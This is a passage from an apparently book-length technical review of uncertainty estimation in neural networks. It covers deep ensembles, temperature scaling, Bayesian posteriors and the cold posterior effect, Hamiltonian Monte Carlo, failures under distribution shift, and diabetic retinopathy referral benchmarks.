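μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ and σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

If five networks predict that an obstacle is 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 metres away, each with a variance of 1, their combined prediction has a mean of 30 and a variance of 3. The networks' own noise estimates account for 1 of that variance, and the differences between their predicted distances account for 2.

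Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensemble on the same ten regression datasets as Gal and Ghahramani. It had a better log-likelihood than MC dropout on eight of them, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. Its typical error was larger on eight of the ten. Part of the gain in log-likelihood may come from the fact that the ensemble estimated noise separately for each input, while Gal and Ghahramani had used one noise level for a whole dataset.

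The results on unfamiliar images were more relevant to safety. Networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, for which no answer could be right. MC dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters. The ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as it gained members, and its networks' predictions differed least on the letter I, which looks like a 1. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. This improvement gave developers a reason to use an ensemble even if they had no interest in uncertainty, but five networks took five times as much training and memory.

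### One number fitted after training

Guo and colleagues proposed something cheaper still. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's raw scores z by one number T before the softmax:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

In the earlier example of three dog breeds, T = 3 turns raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0, and the top breed's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.67. A developer picks the T that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

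| Network and dataset | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. One that fitted a matrix of numbers overfitted the held-out examples, which raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

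Guo and colleagues assumed that held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling cannot recognise an unfamiliar input. In a two-class problem, dividing the logits by the temperature T never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so a network that is more confident about an unfamiliar input than about most familiar ones will remain so after scaling.

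### Calibration under growing distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. The team, from Google and DeepMind, tested seven approaches: a plain network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference over all weights, and versions of dropout and variational inference that saved compute by treating only the last layer as random.

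They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity each. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits by growing amounts. For text, they trained on ten newsgroup topics and tested on ten others, and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They also used 37 million online advertising records, replacing a growing share of the categories with random ones. The last dataset was bacterial DNA sequences, with 10 known classes and 60 unknown ones.

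The table gives the expected calibration error across all distorted versions of each image dataset. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
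| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | none | none |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion but fell behind other methods as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, it did worse than no correction. These results bear on a disagreement about the cause of overconfidence, which Guo and colleagues linked to network size and training, and Wilson and Izmailov blamed on the neglect of epistemic uncertainty. If rescaling had fixed the cause, it should have worked better under shift.

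Ensembles did best overall. On ImageNet, the ensemble had a median Brier score of 0.667, compared with 0.733 for the plain network and 0.754 for MC dropout. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better, and it also penalises predictions that are well calibrated but uninformative. A low calibration error can be misleading, since MC dropout was much better calibrated than the plain network but had a worse Brier score.

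Variational inference was the most traditionally Bayesian method in the comparison, and its results depended heavily on scale. On handwritten digits, it was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but clearly the best under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet or on the text network, and they left it out of the main comparison on the advertising data because it performed too poorly. They warned that the ranking on digits did not carry over to other datasets, and much of the early evidence for Bayesian networks had come from digits.

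Last-layer methods were also disappointing. Kendall and Gal had suggested using dropout only in the last few layers to avoid the delay of repeated passes. A network with dropout only before the last layer was no better calibrated than the plain network on distorted CIFAR-10 images, although it matched temperature scaling on ImageNet.

No method stayed reliable as the shift grew. In the DNA test, which mixed known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher. An operator who let the system act alone above that threshold would have accepted more than three times as many errors as the confidence implied.

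### Would one larger network do the same?

Ovadia and colleagues checked whether ensembles did better only because they had more weights. They doubled the number of filters (the units that detect image patterns) in the plain and dropout networks, and found no improvement under medium or strong shift. They also found that most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five networks.

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) thought many published comparisons on data similar to the training data were unfair. A method can have a poor log-likelihood merely because its temperature is wrong, which a developer can correct in seconds. They therefore gave every method its best temperature before comparing them, and much of the Bayesian advantage disappeared. On three common image networks, ordinary training matched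 variational inference, dropout and a third Bayesian approximation in most cases.

They then expressed each method's performance as the number of separately trained networks that would do equally well. Most of the popular techniques averaged dozens of predictions but performed only as well as a few independently trained networks. Averaging one network's predictions over altered copies of the same image, such as crops, was surprisingly competitive, even though it does not model uncertainty about the weights.

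In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether ensembles are needed. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals its members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. For example, if one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives each class 0.5, the averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.42, of which 0.34 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.08 is their disagreement.

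Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the increase came from images on which the single networks were already less sure. At any given level of the members' own uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on both kinds of image. This suggests that disagreement does not detect unfamiliar inputs in a way that no single network can.

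They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed nearly as well. Both improved on a small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data. Across many architectures, a single network's performance on familiar data predicted its performance on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend.

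This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, whose wider networks did not help. The difference may be that Abe and colleagues compared models that performed equally well on familiar data, whereas Ovadia and colleagues doubled the filters, which may not have been enough to match the ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledged that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regarded ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance. Their shifted datasets also kept the original classes, so the results provide little evidence about inputs with no correct label, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, where ensembles had looked strongest.

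### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. In their view, a Bayesian model average assumes that one setting of the weights is right and spreads probability over many settings only because the data have not yet identified the right one. An ensemble instead combines several models into a more powerful one, which can help when no single model is right.

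*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) rejected the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. An ordinary network represents the posterior by a single point, while an ensemble uses several points that each fit the data well. If those networks make different predictions, they approximate the average over the posterior better than a Gaussian around one solution, which mostly adds near-copies of the same network. Wilson also argued that a deep ensemble, like a posterior, converges on one answer when the data determine it. On this view, Ovadia and colleagues had compared good and bad approximations to the same average. Foong (2019) gives some support to this view by proving that MC dropout and independent Gaussians cannot represent certain simple patterns of uncertainty.

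Whether ensembles are approximate Bayesian averages or a rival method affects where research effort should go. If they are approximate Bayesian averages, their success is a reason to look for more thorough ones. If they are a rival, a method that needs neither priors nor posteriors overtook years of research on both. The question also matters for the Bayesian car of McAllister and colleagues, who doubted that uncertainties from ensembles could pass meaningfully from one component to the next. Samples from a posterior would follow the ordinary rules of probability.

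The parked car shows that a plain ensemble can be far from the posterior. Every member trains on all the readings and learns to output their average, so the members agree perfectly whether there are 4 readings or 10,000. Their disagreement therefore understates the uncertainty about the distance, which MC dropout overstated. Osband and colleagues correct this by training each member on a randomly perturbed version of the data and adding to its output a second, random network that stays fixed during training. The members then agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. For linear models with bell-curve noise, a version of this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior. Abe and colleagues also warned against treating the members of an ordinary ensemble as posterior samples, because exact Bayesian inference did show extra disagreement on unfamiliar inputs in their tests.

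Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) settled the formal side of the dispute in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior from the data. They proved that if the prior may take any form, the priors that make the data most probable are exactly those that put all their probability on the networks that best fit the training data. These networks all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is therefore an exact Bayesian average under such a prior.

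This shows that Wilson's description was correct, but it does not make an ensemble's uncertainty more trustworthy. The proof uses a prior that rules out every network except the few that training found, and nobody would have held that prior before training. A single network that reaches the best fit also meets the proof's conditions, with a prior that allows only that network. Yet Bayesian averaging was supposed to fix the confidence that a single network has on unfamiliar inputs.

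## 2019 to 2022: testing the posterior itself

By 2019, variational inference and MC dropout had lost to ensembles in most large comparisons. The approximations might have been too far from the true posterior, so that better ones would help, or the true posterior might itself predict badly, in which case better approximations could make predictions worse. Benchmark scores couldn't show which explanation was right. Over the next three years, several groups studied the two separately, first with proofs about small networks and then by using hundreds of processors to sample from something close to the true posterior of an image classifier.

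### The gap between two clusters

When measurements fall into two clusters with a gap between them, many curves pass through both clusters but diverge in the gap, so the error bars should be narrow at the clusters and wide between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proved that two of the most popular approximations cannot produce such error bars in a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

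The first theorem covers variational inference with an independent bell curve for every weight, as in Bayes by Backprop. Let p and q be inputs on opposite sides of the origin, and let r lie on the straight line between them, which passes through the origin, closer to the origin than either. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

where f is the network's output. The second theorem covers MC dropout that leaves the inputs switched on. There the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it can never exceed the larger of the values at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can reach at most 0.14 in the gap with bell curves and 0.1 with dropout, however wide the gap is.

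The reason is easiest to see with the first layer held fixed. The variance of the output is then

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Here aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, which is linear in x; ψ replaces negative values with zero; wᵢ is the unit's output weight; and b is an offset. Each squared term is flat at zero and then rises like a parabola, and a sum of such curves cannot have a hump. A hump would require correlated output weights, so that their variations cancel at the clusters but not in the gap. Both approximations treat the weights as independent, so a different prior or longer training cannot fix the problem.

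The true posterior is much less certain in the gap between the data than at the data. Foong and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow and accurate method, and compared it with the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. The two agreed closely, and both showed this drop in certainty. Variational inference and MC dropout were equally confident in both places.

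To test whether this matters beyond problems simple enough to draw, Foong and colleagues used a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They gave each method five labelled examples, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the example whose prediction was most uncertain under that method. The table shows the test error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

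| Method | How it chose examples | Error, one hidden layer | Error, four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | Most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | At random | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Independent bell curves | Most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Independent bell curves | At random | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | Most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.45 |
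| MC dropout | At random | 0.22 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by the variational uncertainty gave six times the error of choosing at random. The method kept selecting examples at the edge of the data and took none from the clusters nearest the middle, as the theorem suggests it would. Exact inference cut the error by two thirds or more, so on this problem at least, the failure came from the approximation and not from the Bayesian model.

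### Does depth help?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued in *Liberty or Depth* that assuming independent weights does much less harm in networks with many layers, like those used in practice. Suppose two outputs are a·u·x and b·u·x, where a, b and u are independent weights. The effective weights on x are a·u and b·u. If a and b are both close to 1 and u varies from draw to draw, both effective weights rise and fall with u, so they are correlated. For networks without non-linear steps, they proved that three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of effective weights.

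Farquhar and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that a network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match the predictions of any true posterior arbitrarily closely. But the second layer may have to be enormous, and they acknowledged that variational inference might not find the matching distribution.

The experiments looked for signs that depth can make up for ignoring correlations between weights. They sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two bell-shaped distributions to the samples, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much less accurate for shallow networks but barely affected it for deeper ones. The paper also collects results on ImageNet. For a 152-layer network, a method without correlations classified 80.0% of images correctly, and its version with correlations classified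 79.1%. But the calibration error was 0.057 without correlations and 0.028 with them, and calibration matters more for safety.

Foong and colleagues had a similar theorem for two hidden layers, so the disagreement was about what training finds. They measured error bars along the line between the two clusters for networks with one to ten hidden layers. Both approximations were often overconfident in the gap by a factor of about ten, and extra depth did not help. When they started training from weights that already gave the right error bars, training removed the extra width in the gap, so the variational objective itself was at least partly responsible. Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), reports a milder result, in which a three-layer network had considerable uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave.

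Neither side's evidence is conclusive for large networks. Good ImageNet scores do not rule out overconfidence between clusters, and the cluster experiments used small problems because only those have a trustworthy reference answer.

### A posterior that improves when sharpened

The propulsion results suggested that researchers should keep improving their approximations. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) cast doubt on that goal. They began by noting that, as of early 2020, nobody had publicised a deployment of Bayesian neural networks in industry, despite five years of better and faster approximations.

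Their experiments used the tempered posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has a temperature T of 1. Lower temperatures sharpen it, and as T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the single most probable setting of the weights, which is roughly what ordinary training looks for. If one network is 1.5 times as probable as another at T = 1, the ratio at T = 0.1 becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the second network hardly counts. Apart from a change to the prior, using T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting each training example ten times. In the parked car example, four distance readings would count as 40, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 metres to 0.16 even though there is no new information.

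Wenzel and colleagues found that sharpening improved predictions, although by this reasoning it should have made them worse. They called this the cold posterior effect. They tested a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier that judged whether film reviews were favourable. On images, the average over networks sampled at T = 1 was less accurate than one ordinary network. Accuracy rose once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat both the T = 1 result and the single network. Cooling also improved calibration on images. For text, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

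Other researchers had been sharpening their posteriors for years, often without drawing attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues listed four sampling papers that used temperatures below 1, one of them because of a programming mistake. In variational inference, researchers usually shrank the KL term, the penalty for departing from the prior. Ashukha and colleagues had multiplied it by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1. Much of the apparent success of Bayesian deep learning had come from methods that overcounted the evidence.

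The fault could lie in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior. For speed, the sampler added noise to ordinary training steps and used small batches of data. It agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a test on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior. T = 1 has to be best on average for such data, and both methods did best there. Changing the batch size on the real tasks did not remove the effect either.

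The prior seemed a more likely cause. It was a standard bell curve for every weight. When Wenzel and colleagues drew untrained networks from it, a typical one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. Widening or narrowing the bell curves did not remove the effect, though, so they had evidence against the prior but could not fix it.

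### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 processors

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled the posterior as accurately as they could, however much compute it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that Neal had applied to small networks in the 1990s.

Imagine a landscape with one dimension per weight, in which more probable settings lie lower. The sampler places a ball at the current setting, pushes it in a random direction and lets it roll for a while. Where it ends up is the next sample. The momentum from the push can carry the ball over ridges and far from its starting point, so successive samples differ more than they would in a random walk. A computer imitates the rolling in small steps of size Δ:

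m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇f(w)
w ← w + Δ m
m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇f(w)

Here m is the momentum, f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), and ∇f is its gradient, computed on the whole training set. An exact simulation would conserve the total energy, H = −f(w) + ½‖m‖², but the small steps introduce errors. To correct for them, the sampler accepts the new weights at the end with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)) and otherwise keeps the old ones. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior exactly, but no test can prove that a run was long enough.

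Izmailov and colleagues applied this method to nearly the same two networks as Wenzel and colleagues, using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, leaving 720 networks. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, about 120,000 times the 500 passes needed to train one ordinary network. They said explicitly that the method was meant for measurement, not practical use.

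| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, distorted CIFAR-10 | Same answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Cheap sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On familiar images, the careful posterior average was the best or close to it and needed no sharpening. The last column supports Wilson's view of ensembles, because the ensemble agreed with the reference more often than variational inference did, even though only variational inference is called Bayesian.

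The ranking reversed on distorted images. Averaging 720 carefully sampled networks was no more accurate than using one ordinary network, and at high levels of distortion it was less accurate. The approximations that needed less computation all did better. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that a Bayesian method's good results on corrupted data in earlier work might be a sign that it approximated the posterior poorly.

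The same study also tested whether low confidence could identify images from classes that were not in the training data. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. For images of house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85. A specialised detector that needed no distribution over weights scored 0.99. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, all three methods scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo improved detection over the ensemble, but a developer who only wanted to detect unfamiliar images had a better method available that needed less computation.

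### Why sharpening had helped

Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior did not need cooling, contradicting Wenzel and colleagues. They attributed the earlier result to data augmentation, which means training a network on flipped and shifted copies of each image. If five copies of a photograph carry more information than one, but the formula still includes them as a single example, the posterior is too wide, and a temperature below 1 partly corrects it. When Izmailov and colleagues switched augmentation off in Wenzel's own code, the need for cooling disappeared in the image experiments.

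Wenzel and colleagues had considered this possibility under the name "dirty likelihood". Augmentation, dropout and batch normalisation (which makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch) all mean that the training objective no longer uses a proper likelihood. They thought the effect persisted in an image classifier trained without these techniques, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing near-best performance at T = 1.

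Augmentation cannot explain the text results, since that classifier already had a clean likelihood. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best at T = 1 on text too. Wenzel's and Izmailov's teams used different samplers and different priors (the variance for each weight was 1 in Wenzel's experiments and about 1/40 in Izmailov's), and either could account for the difference in their results.

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites several later explanations, including dataset curation. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if three independent labellers agree that it shows a dog. If each would say "dog" with probability p, all three would say it with probability p³, so a likelihood that uses p counts only a third of the evidence. Popular image collections contain mostly clear examples, so a model that allows for ordinary labelling noise will be too cautious about them.

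"If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect" attributes the effect to networks that do not match the training data as well as they should. A posterior that is too wide includes many such networks, and cooling moves probability towards those that fit better. Once the fit is good enough, cooling no longer improves it. This explanation is compatible with the others, since a miscounted likelihood and a bad prior can both cause underfitting.

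Wilson and Izmailov had offered a more general defence, that a cold posterior in one model is an ordinary posterior in another model with a modified likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the argument was wrong. It is at least harder to make than it looks, because cooling raises probabilities to a power, and the results may no longer add up to 1. Squaring 0.8 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.64 and 0.04. Rescaling them to add up to 1 produces a different model from the one that cooling uses.

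These explanations counter the claim that Bayes' rule fails on neural networks, but they do not make it easier to use. The ordinary network in Wenzel's experiments, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation reached 89.6%, though the comparison is rough because it used a slightly different network and about a fifth fewer images. Still, a developer would be unlikely to give up augmentation, a standard technique, and use 120,000 times as much computation for a less accurate classifier.

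### Dead pixels

The failure on distorted images was more serious for safety, because behaviour under distribution shift was the main reason to want a posterior. In the companion paper *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced much of this failure to the prior. Their first example was pixelated CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average classified 44% correctly and a single ordinary network 69%, even though the Bayesian average was over five percentage points better on clean images.

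The mechanism is clearest on handwritten digits. The corner pixels of every MNIST training image are black, with value 0. Call such pixels dead. The weight attached to a dead pixel is always multiplied by 0, so it has no effect on any training prediction, and the data contain no information about it. If the prior treats weights as independent, Bayes' rule then leaves the distribution over this weight exactly as it was:

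p(w_dead | D) = p(w_dead)

In each sampled network, the weight on a pixel that was always zero in training is a random draw from the prior. This does no harm until an image has specks in the corner, where such pixels lie. Suppose 100 of these dead pixels take the value 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. Together they change a hidden unit's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5, which can easily outweigh the digit's contribution.

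Ordinary training avoids this almost by accident. Weight decay pulls towards zero any weight that does not improve the fit, so the network ignores the corners, whatever appears in them. An ensemble averages such networks, so it ignores the corners too.

Averaging 720 networks does not cancel the distortions from the random pushes, because each push goes through non-linear steps before the averaging. In a linear model, the pushes would cancel.

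Dead pixels are a special case of a more general problem. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same happens for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and for relations within the small patches that an image network scans. Noise breaks such relations, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. Accordingly, the Bayesian networks were competitive on rotated digits, but on foggy or brightened digits one version did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling to T = 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise and reduced it under other distortions.

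If the corners of the training images were always blank, the data cannot show whether those pixels matter, so the network's uncertainty is correct under its own assumptions. But people know that a speck in the corner does not turn a 3 into an 8, and the standard prior leaves that knowledge out. A hospital's new scanner could cause the same problem by adding faint noise to borders that had always been black.

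The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues proposed was to put the missing knowledge into the prior. For the first layer they replaced equal, independent bell curves with

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

N(0, ·) is a multidimensional bell curve centred on zero. Σ describes how the training inputs vary together, α sets the overall width, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number. Along any direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior now has a variance of only ε, so dead weights stay near zero. The new prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many distortions, but on images with altered contrast the Bayesian average was still worse than a single network. It also addresses only a weakness that someone has already found.

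### Can a vague prior be a good one?

Whether standard priors could ever support useful uncertainty had been the subject of a public quarrel since around the start of 2020. It began when the researcher Carles Gelada wrote on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Gelada and Buckman then set out the argument in a blog post:

1. Some networks fit the training data perfectly and are wrong on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network can memorise correct and false labels together, so one can build such a network on purpose.
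2. The function that is right everywhere also fits the training data perfectly. The likelihood is therefore the same for both.
3. By Bayes' rule, two functions with the same likelihood keep the ratio of probabilities that they had under the prior.
4. If the prior rates them about equally, the posterior does too, and the uncertainty about new inputs never shrinks, however large the dataset.
5. The usual bell-curve priors probably do rate them about equally.

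The first four steps are sound. Data alone cannot determine how a network generalises, so the prior has to favour functions that generalise well. The conclusion then depends on the fifth step, which Gelada and Buckman supported with two observations. A bell-curve prior gives similar probability to nearby settings of the weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their random start, whether the labels are true or false. Networks that generalise well should therefore lie close to networks that generalise badly and have similar prior probability. Gelada and Buckman labelled this part "pure speculation". The argument also compares individual settings, while the Bayesian model average depends on how much of the space of weights each kind of function occupies. If far more settings generalise well than badly, the average will favour good predictions even when all settings are equally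 probable.

Wilson, who had already answered the tweets, rejected the fifth step. He argued that the relevant prior is the one over functions, which the architecture largely determines. A vague prior on the weights of an image network still gives a structured prior over functions, because the network treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears in the picture, whereas a vague prior placed directly on functions would be useless white noise. The network's structure is also why ordinary training generalises. He conceded that any prior will be imperfect, but argued that the alternative, a single network, ignores epistemic uncertainty altogether.

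Gelada and Buckman also suggested that Bayesian networks might work in practice only because their approximations stay far from a true posterior that is useless. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results are evidence against this, and show that Wilson was right about familiar data. If the prior did not favour networks that generalise, then with ten classes an accurate posterior average should have been right on about 10% of new CIFAR-10 images. It was right on 89.6%. Changing the width or shape of the prior also made little difference. On film reviews, three kinds of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

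The critics had the stronger case on shifted data. The architecture did not prevent the dead-pixel failure, and approximations that needed less computation worked better there because they were not faithful to the posterior. Gelada and Buckman had asked Bayesians for evidence that their priors were good. By 2021, the best available evidence indicated that the standard priors were poor for shifted inputs, which matter most to safety.

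### What counts as a good approximation?

Some people prefer Bayesian methods regardless of benchmark results, because they hold that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to update beliefs. One argument for this, the Dutch book, is about betting. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they have paid £1.20 for a certain £1. Only people whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability are safe from such bets. Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes argued for the same laws in another way, deriving them from a few assumptions about consistent reasoning.

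Farquhar, who wrote his thesis under Gal's supervision and had Wilson as an examiner, pointed out that these arguments do not cover the approximate inference that everyone uses with neural networks. They treat reasoning as either rational or irrational, with no degrees in between, and all approximate inference counts as irrational. Someone who bets as if rain and no rain each had a 51% chance still loses money for certain. The arguments therefore give no reason to prefer variational inference to dropout, or either of them to an ensemble.

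Which approximation is closest to the true posterior depends on how one measures distance. If the posterior has two separate peaks, minimising the KL divergence used in variational inference gives a bell curve that fits one peak and misses the other. Swapping the divergence's arguments gives a wide curve that covers both. The dead-pixel case had also shown that a closer approximation to the posterior can make worse predictions.

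Farquhar proposed judging an approximation by its expected usefulness for a particular decision, measured on data the model has not seen. He still thought Bayesian methods could be valuable, for example in identifying which new observations would be most informative. But he described his test as largely frequentist, meaning that it followed the rival school of statistics, which judges a method by how often it gets things right. The test gives a Bayesian network no automatic advantage over an ensemble or a rescaled softmax, so a developer has to compare them on the task at hand.

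## 2019 to 2026: what safety engineers of cars, medical devices and aircraft adopted

Farquhar wanted to judge uncertainty estimates by how well they support a particular decision, and medical researchers already had a suitable one in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of many people who turn out to be healthy. Software could decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a doctor, as Gal had suggested. Two benchmarks tested whether Bayesian methods pick the right cases to pass on. Meanwhile, the bodies that write safety rules for cars and aircraft had to decide what evidence to ask for before any neural network goes into service.

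### Which scans should a doctor see?

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, trained networks to recognise sight-threatening disease (grade 2 or above) using 35,126 retinal photographs that specialists had graded from 0 to 4. They measured the networks' uncertainty about each test scan by the entropy of the averaged prediction. They then removed the most uncertain scans, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest. If uncertainty is high where the network is wrong, accuracy rises as they refer more scans, whereas referring scans at random leaves it about the same.

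They repeated the test on photographs from India, where both the equipment and the population were different. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Original data, no referral | Original data, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Plain network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
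| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

This is some of the best evidence for Bayesian methods. MC dropout used the same trained weights as the plain network but averaged 100 random passes. Without referral the two were almost equally accurate, so the difference after referral comes from the uncertainty estimates. On the Indian scans, the plain network's uncertainty estimates were hardly better than chance at selecting cases to refer.

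These networks were weak, however. Only 19.2% of the original test scans showed sight-threatening disease, so a program that called every scan healthy would have been right 80.8% of the time. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended the benchmark in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, using a network about ten times as large. With half the familiar scans referred, the plain network was 95.9% accurate, MC dropout 97.4% and an ensemble of three 97.2%. MC dropout's advantage over the plain network fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.5, although in both studies it made about 37% fewer errors on the scans that were not referred. In the second study, part of that advantage came from the dropout network's higher accuracy before any scans were referred.

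### Severe cases and a new country

In the first of two distribution-shift tests, Band and colleagues trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. All these patients were ill, so every error was a missed diagnosis. MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the scans to doctors, while the plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The other variational methods did worse than the plain network. Ordinary variational inference assigned low uncertainty to many severe cases that it missed, so the system would not have referred those patients.

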